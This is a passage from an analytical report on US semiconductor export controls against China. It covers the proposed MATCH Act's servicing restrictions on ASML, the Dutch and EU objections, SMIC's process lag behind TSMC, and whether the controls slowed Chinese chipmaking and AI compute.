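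The effect would then depend on which licences the Commerce Department granted. The department could allow work at fabs that make 28nm chips and refuse it at SMIC's advanced lines, which would concentrate the damage where the sponsors want it. But a fab that kept ASML's engineers for its older lines could use what it learned from them, and perhaps parts obtained through them, on its advanced lines. If the department granted most applications, the clause would have little effect on output.

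Any effect would also take time. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the allies' deadline would fall between late May and late October 2027, depending on the version of the bill and whether officials granted an extension. By IO+'s figure of 12 to 18 months, yields would then start to fall between about May 2028 and April 2029. Chinese fabs would have at least five months before the deadline to collect spare parts and train staff.

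### Status of the bill and the Dutch response

The MATCH Act had not become law as of 4 December 2026. Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the bill needed to be included in the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and its final text was not yet public. The Hindustan Times reported that allies would have eight months to comply. That matches both the House deadline of 240 days and the Senate's 150 days plus a 90-day extension, so it doesn't show which timetable the final bill contains.

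The Dutch government rejects the bill mainly because it would let Washington decide what a Dutch company may sell. The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+ reports that the government prefers to judge licences case by case, as its own rules already allow.

Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extraordinarily unwise, and unnecessary given the existing rules. His cabinet and the lower house of parliament have written to Congress. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that the European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also argued that allies should decide on export controls together. Ricketts refused to amend the bill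 to protect European industry.

Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* reports that Dutch Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma still wanted to stop the MATCH Act after its servicing clause was softened, and would consider how to resist its application if it passed.

ASML has a lot of money at stake, but the published estimates measure different things. IO+ puts the company's service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and the total sales at risk at up to $9 billion. It also reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%. On ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be about €4.7 billion, several times the usual estimate of its service revenue in China, so his figure probably includes lost machine sales as well.

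Complying could also expose ASML to penalties in China, which adopted decrees in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to follow foreign sanctions. In the United States, *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, argues against the act on the grounds that fixed deadlines would weaken the president's negotiating position and that the Dutch had already aligned their rules in 2024 without such a law. Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. He would not say whether his government would use ASML's position as leverage, although American chipmakers also depend on ASML's machines.

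## Would Chinese chipmaking be further ahead without the controls?

Nobody can observe what SMIC would have built with an EUV scanner, so any estimate of the controls' effect compares what happened with a guess about what would have happened otherwise. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Beijing presented Huawei's phones, with their Chinese-made chips, as early evidence that China was out-innovating the controls. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said that "the export controls are working because that chip is years behind". Beijing was comparing the phones with having no such phones, and Raimondo was comparing the chip with the best one on sale, but neither compared it with the chip SMIC would have made if it could have bought any machine.

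"Without the controls" can also mean two things. If the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC but left chipmaking equipment alone, SMIC would have had both EUV and Huawei's orders. If it had imposed no controls at all, Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC. China's phones and AI processors would then be better, but its fabs might be worse, because SMIC would lack its most demanding customer. Patel and colleagues compare Huawei's role at SMIC with that of Apple, whose large early orders give TSMC the volume it needs to raise yields.

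The most useful evidence comes from comparisons: SMIC's lag before and after 2019, SMIC's record against that of foundries that could buy any machine, analysts' forecasts against what happened, and studies of companies that a rule did and did not cover.

### The lag in years

| Process or density | TSMC's first volume production | SMIC's first volume production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm, by name | 2011 | 2015 | about 4 years |
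| 16nm and 14nm, by name | 2015 | 2019 | about 4 years |
| 91 to 93 MTr/mm² | N7, 2018 | N+2, 2023 | about 5 years |
| 105 to 113 MTr/mm² | N7+, 2019, and N6, 2020 | N+3, 2025 | 5 to 6 years |
| about 138 MTr/mm² | N5, 2020 | none by December 2026 | more than 6 years |

The first two rows match processes by node name, so they are rougher than the rest. N7 has the same gate pitch and cell height as N6, and with a double diffusion break between cells, its density by the formula is 91 MTr/mm². TSMC advertised N7+, its first process with EUV, as 15% to 20% denser than N7. The SMIC dates from 2023 on are the years when analysts found the process in a product, so production may have begun some months earlier. If N+1, which turned up in a bitcoin miner in 2022, counts as the first 7nm-class process, the 7nm lag was also about four years.

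If SMIC had stayed four years behind TSMC, it would have reached N7 density in 2022, N6 density in 2023 or 2024, and N5 density in 2024. It actually reached N7 density in 2022 or 2023 and N6 density in 2025, and it will probably not reach N5 density before 2028. On this assumption, the controls delayed SMIC by at most a year at 7nm, one or two years at N6 density, and at least four years at N5 density. This pattern is consistent with the number of EUV layers each process needs, which is few at 7nm and more than ten at 5nm.

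The assumption is weak, though, because it rests on two earlier generations. GlobalFoundries and UMC, two of the largest contract chipmakers, both stopped pursuing 7nm in about 2018 even though they could buy any machine, and Intel was three years late with its equivalent. SMIC might have given up or been late too, or its subsidies and the engineers it recruited from TSMC might have helped it catch up.

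China lags further in quantity than in density. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC used ASML's NXT:1980i immersion scanner to bring N7 to more than 100,000 wafers a month. Estimates of China's output at 7nm and below in 2025 and 2026 range from under 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month.

### The scanner SMIC ordered and the supplier Huawei lost

SMIC ordered an EUV scanner from ASML in 2018, reportedly for about $120 million. According to IO+, the Dutch government stopped the sale at the last minute. At 145 wafers an hour, the average given earlier for a later EUV model, one scanner makes about 104,000 exposures a month, enough for some 10,000 wafers with ten EUV layers each. The model SMIC ordered was slower, and SMIC would have needed years to learn to use it, as TSMC did before 2019. Even so, a 2019 delivery could plausibly have led to a 5nm-class process by the mid-2020s.

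Huawei's loss came sooner and is easier to measure. Ahmad and Wagner note that Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's N7+ process and, with Apple, among the first for N5, until American rules ended the relationship in late 2020. The chip in its flagship phone of late 2025 was therefore made on a process about as dense as the one TSMC was using for Huawei in 2019. Huawei's last processor from TSMC had two large cores and one small core for running AI models, whereas its first ones from SMIC had only one of each, probably to save chip area.

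This setback came from the ban on TSMC's foundry services, not from the controls on equipment. The equipment controls then determined how fast SMIC could replace TSMC.

### Have the controls held a widening gap?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and Saif Khan, a former technology official at the US National Security Council, credit the controls with America's lead in AI. Khan calls them "directly responsible" for it in endorsements published by the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Manufacturing Dive that the equipment controls had been "critical". The best evidence for this view is McGuire's own projection that Huawei's computing power will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027.

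Each extra year of lag widens the performance gap more when the leader is improving quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre processors in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a company four years behind has processors about one-seventh as fast, and a company six years behind about one-eighteenth. Processors do not follow this trend exactly, because their speed depends on design as well as the manufacturing process. But with the leader improving this quickly, China can improve every year and still fall further behind.

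It is less certain that the equipment controls caused the gap. Nvidia and TSMC already led their industries in 2019, so the controls can only have preserved or widened an existing lead. In 2025 high-bandwidth memory limited Huawei's production more than wafers did, and many of Huawei's dies still came from TSMC. The restrictions on memory and on TSMC's services therefore constrained Huawei more that year than the restrictions on scanners did. The equipment controls became more important in 2026, when Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was due to run out.

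### Did they leave immersion scanners open too long?

The sponsors of the MATCH Act think the policy was right but had gaps. Senator Ricketts calls the rules "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing gets around with front companies (Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts, 2026). McGuire adds that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second-largest Japanese one and the third-largest American one. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls immersion lithography China's most controllable choke point because the machines need constant servicing by their manufacturers.

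The sponsors have strong evidence that the permitted machines were good enough to make 7nm chips. TSMC had made them in volume on ASML's 1980i. Dutch rules let ASML sell that model until September 2024, though American restrictions applied from late 2023. Patel and colleagues also alleged in 2023 that toolmakers were selling SMIC etching and deposition machines for "28nm" lines, that SMIC then used them for 7nm, and that Washington kept granting licences.

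European officials reject the charge. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said of Europe's controls that "there is no leakage", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. The two sides may be describing different things, since Šefčovič was defending how Europe enforces its rules, while much of the sponsors' complaint is about sales that those rules allowed.

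Timing is the harder problem for the sponsors' argument. Patel and colleagues heard that SMIC already had well over 30 advanced immersion scanners in September 2023 and would put 15 of them in its first 7nm fab. At the earlier figure of roughly 1,000 wafers a month per scanner, 30 scanners could process 30,000 wafers a month. A complete ban in late 2023 would therefore have come too late to prevent N+2 or N+3. It would have needed to start around 2019, when these scanners were normally used for 28nm chips and few officials thought they could support 7nm at scale.

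A later ban would still have limited expansion. Chinese fabs have bought more than half of their current machines since the end of 2023, and those machines make it easier for memory makers to grow and for China to work toward producing 100,000 advanced wafers a month.

### Did they raise costs without stopping progress?

SemiAnalysis has moved towards this position from a harsher one. In September 2023, its writers Patel and colleagues wrote that the sanctions "have failed". In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner wrote that the controls had "changed China's optimization problem rather than ending it" and that China was not closing the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

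The 2023 article estimated that making a 5nm-class chip without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography is about 30% of the cost of such a process, so the wafer would cost a little under 20% more, before any loss of yield. Patel and colleagues had also heard that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice as many as TSMC's N5 and N6. By the simple yield model, 43% of 600-square-millimetre AI dies would work at that density, compared with 66% at half the density. If the higher wafer cost and defect density applied to the same process, each working AI die would cost about 1.8 times as much as with EUV, and a 107-square-millimetre phone die about 1.3 times as much.

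The defect figure is hearsay, but it agrees with the 40% yield that industry insiders later gave the Hindustan Times. At those rates, a government or a captive customer could probably bear the costs.

But cost is only part of the effect. SMIC reached N6 density a year or two later than its old lag implies, and it has not reached N5 density. In the earlier 5nm-class example, the extra exposures alone cut the output of a fixed set of scanners by 40%. A fab can spend its way out of that loss only while it can still buy scanners. "Raised cost without stopping progress" is accurate about whether SMIC can make better chips, but it understates how much later they arrive and how few there are.

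The 2023 forecast of a true 5nm chip by 2026 assumed unchanged restrictions. The rules then tightened, and N+3 came out closer to 6nm, which also suggests that the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking.

### Did they speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, accepts some restrictions on security grounds but thinks broad ones backfire. "If you restrict too much, you create desperation", he told the Financial Times, as quoted in Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China* (translated). He argues that this pushes Chinese companies to develop their own technology faster and could turn them into strong competitors. The Dutch government also opposes the MATCH Act, though mainly because it wants to decide on Dutch exports itself.

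China wanted to make its own chips and tools before the controls existed. The state set up its first large semiconductor fund in 2014, and in 2015 the Made in China 2025 plan called for 70% self-sufficiency in core components by 2025. Chinese capacity for older chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. That growth began five years before the Dutch held back SMIC's EUV scanner. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, warned in the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, according to IO+.

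Policy alone, however, did not make Chinese fabs use Chinese machines. A fab manager who can buy a proven American etcher has little reason to risk wafers on a new local one. The controls gave fabs a reason to take that risk, and Chinese suppliers' share of the home market has more than doubled since 2021. CSIS reports that Chinese buyers of older chips now choose domestic suppliers partly to protect themselves against further controls, but also because of government pressure and better Chinese products.

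Huawei is the clearest case. According to American Affairs, it is at the centre of a network of about 2,000 companies, about thirty of which work on advanced lithography. Huawei designed its 2023 to 2025 phone processors without access to the main Western design software. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants the network to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Rasser, an expert interviewed by The Cipher Brief, thinks this target might be possible for older components and packaging but is "not credible" for the most advanced chips.

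Fouquet is therefore probably right that the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking, but they did not start it. The faster effort cannot offset the loss of foreign scanners until it produces a competitive one, and there is little evidence of that so far.

The claim about lost research income is harder to support for the controls already in force. Chinese spending on foreign equipment rose steeply between 2022 and 2024, partly because buyers were stockpiling, so for a time the threat of controls increased the toolmakers' income. Berliner Zeitung reports that ASML's shares had risen by 88% in a year. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no effect of the recent controls on innovation, and notes that the debate had been largely anecdotal.

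The warnings apply better to a much wider ban. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, models American chipmakers losing the entire Chinese market. Their revenue falls, which could reduce their research spending. The projection covers an extreme case, and chipmakers rather than toolmakers, but the mechanism would be the same for ASML if the MATCH Act cost it the 14% to 15% of revenue that its finance chief has mentioned.

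### What studies of patents and companies have found

Economists have tried to measure these effects by comparing companies or technologies that a restriction covered with similar ones that it did not. The result most favourable to Fouquet's argument comes from a study of an older American rule, introduced in 2007, that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese importers of the restricted goods with importers of goods that narrowly escaped the list. The affected firms imported much less of the restricted products. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, their patenting by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patents in related technologies rose by 65.1%.

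That is good evidence that controls can provoke research, but a substitute for an industrial component is much easier to develop than a lithography scanner. Also, more patents do not guarantee a working machine, as the filings on quadruple patterning show.

Research on the recent restrictions gives a less favourable picture. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in several countries, in restricted and unrestricted fields, before and after the restrictions. In the affected fields, Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40% relative to those at the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization. American applications also fell, by 12% to 90% relative to those from other regions. These figures partly reflect where companies want legal protection, since a Chinese company that no longer expects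 to sell in America has less reason to patent there, even if its engineers invent as much as before.

Tariffs began at about the same time as the export controls, so a study that ignored tariffs could also attribute a decline they caused to the controls. *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) finds that Chinese firms more exposed to American tariffs filed fewer patents, and that their patents became less similar to recent American ones. In the paper's model, these changes in innovation had reduced China's exports to the United States by 3.3% by 2021.

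Some studies of the Entity List find that listed Chinese firms patent less, and others find that they patent more. In January 2026 Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, still described the evidence on the finances of targeted firms as scarce. None of these studies measures how many working chips a fab makes on restricted or substitute equipment, which is the outcome that matters most here.

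### Are "good enough" chips enough?

Ahmad and Wagner argue that Chinese chips can matter strategically without matching TSMC's, if they are good enough for phones, inference, networking and security-sensitive work. If so, judging the controls by a growing lag at the leading edge would overstate what they achieve.

The argument is strongest for uses that need few chips. Patel and colleagues point out that communications and sensors have historically mattered most in war, and that effective drones use hardware much like a phone's. Baumgartner's office says that older Chinese-made chips are now common in American weapons systems, which suggests that many weapons do not need advanced ones. Even a large computing cluster can need few wafers. Patel and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 processors. Huawei would need 9,600 of its 910Cs to match them in total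 processing performance. At a 40% yield, their dies would take about 600 wafers, roughly one day's production at 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei would actually need more, because the 910C performs below its rating, and it would also need the memory. But no plausible control on scanners would stop a government that wanted a cluster of that size from getting one.

Uses that need millions of chips are different. Phones are the simplest example, because Huawei's Kirin processor is good enough for many buyers. Huawei's phones used about 190 million processors a year before the American ban, by Patel and colleagues' count. To make that many at the size and yield assumed earlier, SMIC would need about 44,000 wafers a month, close to the highest estimate of its entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025.

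Inference raises the same problem, because demand grows with the number of users. To match the computing power Nvidia sold in 2025, equivalent to about 12 million H200s, Huawei would need about 78,000 wafers a month for 910C dies alone. Slower chips also need more electricity and more links between them. Most of the demand can remain unmet even if Huawei sells every processor it makes.

How much the "good enough" argument weakens the controls therefore depends on their purpose. Washington's concerns in October 2022 included nuclear weapons design and military decision-making, which may need only a modest number of chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains that the controls also reflected a belief that AI systems improve with larger training runs. The controls are much better suited to limiting the computing power available for such runs than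 to keeping advanced chips out of weapons.

### Why Chinese AI models are weak evidence

Foreign factories made most of the chips used for China's leading AI models, so the fact that these models are sometimes only months behind American ones does not show that the controls on chipmaking equipment failed. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). TSMC makes the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules of 2022. It has the same computing rate and memory bandwidth as the H100 but slower links to other processors. DeepSeek's success is evidence about its engineers and the limits of the 2022 chip rules, and it would have been just as possible if SMIC had never made a 7nm chip.

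Like DeepSeek's models, more than nine in ten of the Chinese language models in Epoch AI's count were trained on Western chips. Patel and colleagues expected China to have more than a million Nvidia processors of A100 class or better by the end of 2024.

Revising the rules on chip sales can also change the model gap, even if Chinese fabs stay the same. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that proposed revisions would shrink the performance gap between the chips China cannot buy and those it can from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Chinese laboratories would then probably train better models, but SMIC would be no closer to a 5nm process.

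Chinese AI models may become more closely tied to domestic chips. CSIS cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese suppliers would reach half of China's AI chip market in 2026. The available evidence on training suggests otherwise, since DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei's processors delayed its next model. A leading model trained entirely on processors from SMIC's lines would be real evidence of progress in Chinese chipmaking. But a cluster matching 200,000 H200s would need only about 16,000 wafers at a 40% yield, so one such model would be weak evidence that SMIC could supply a whole industry.
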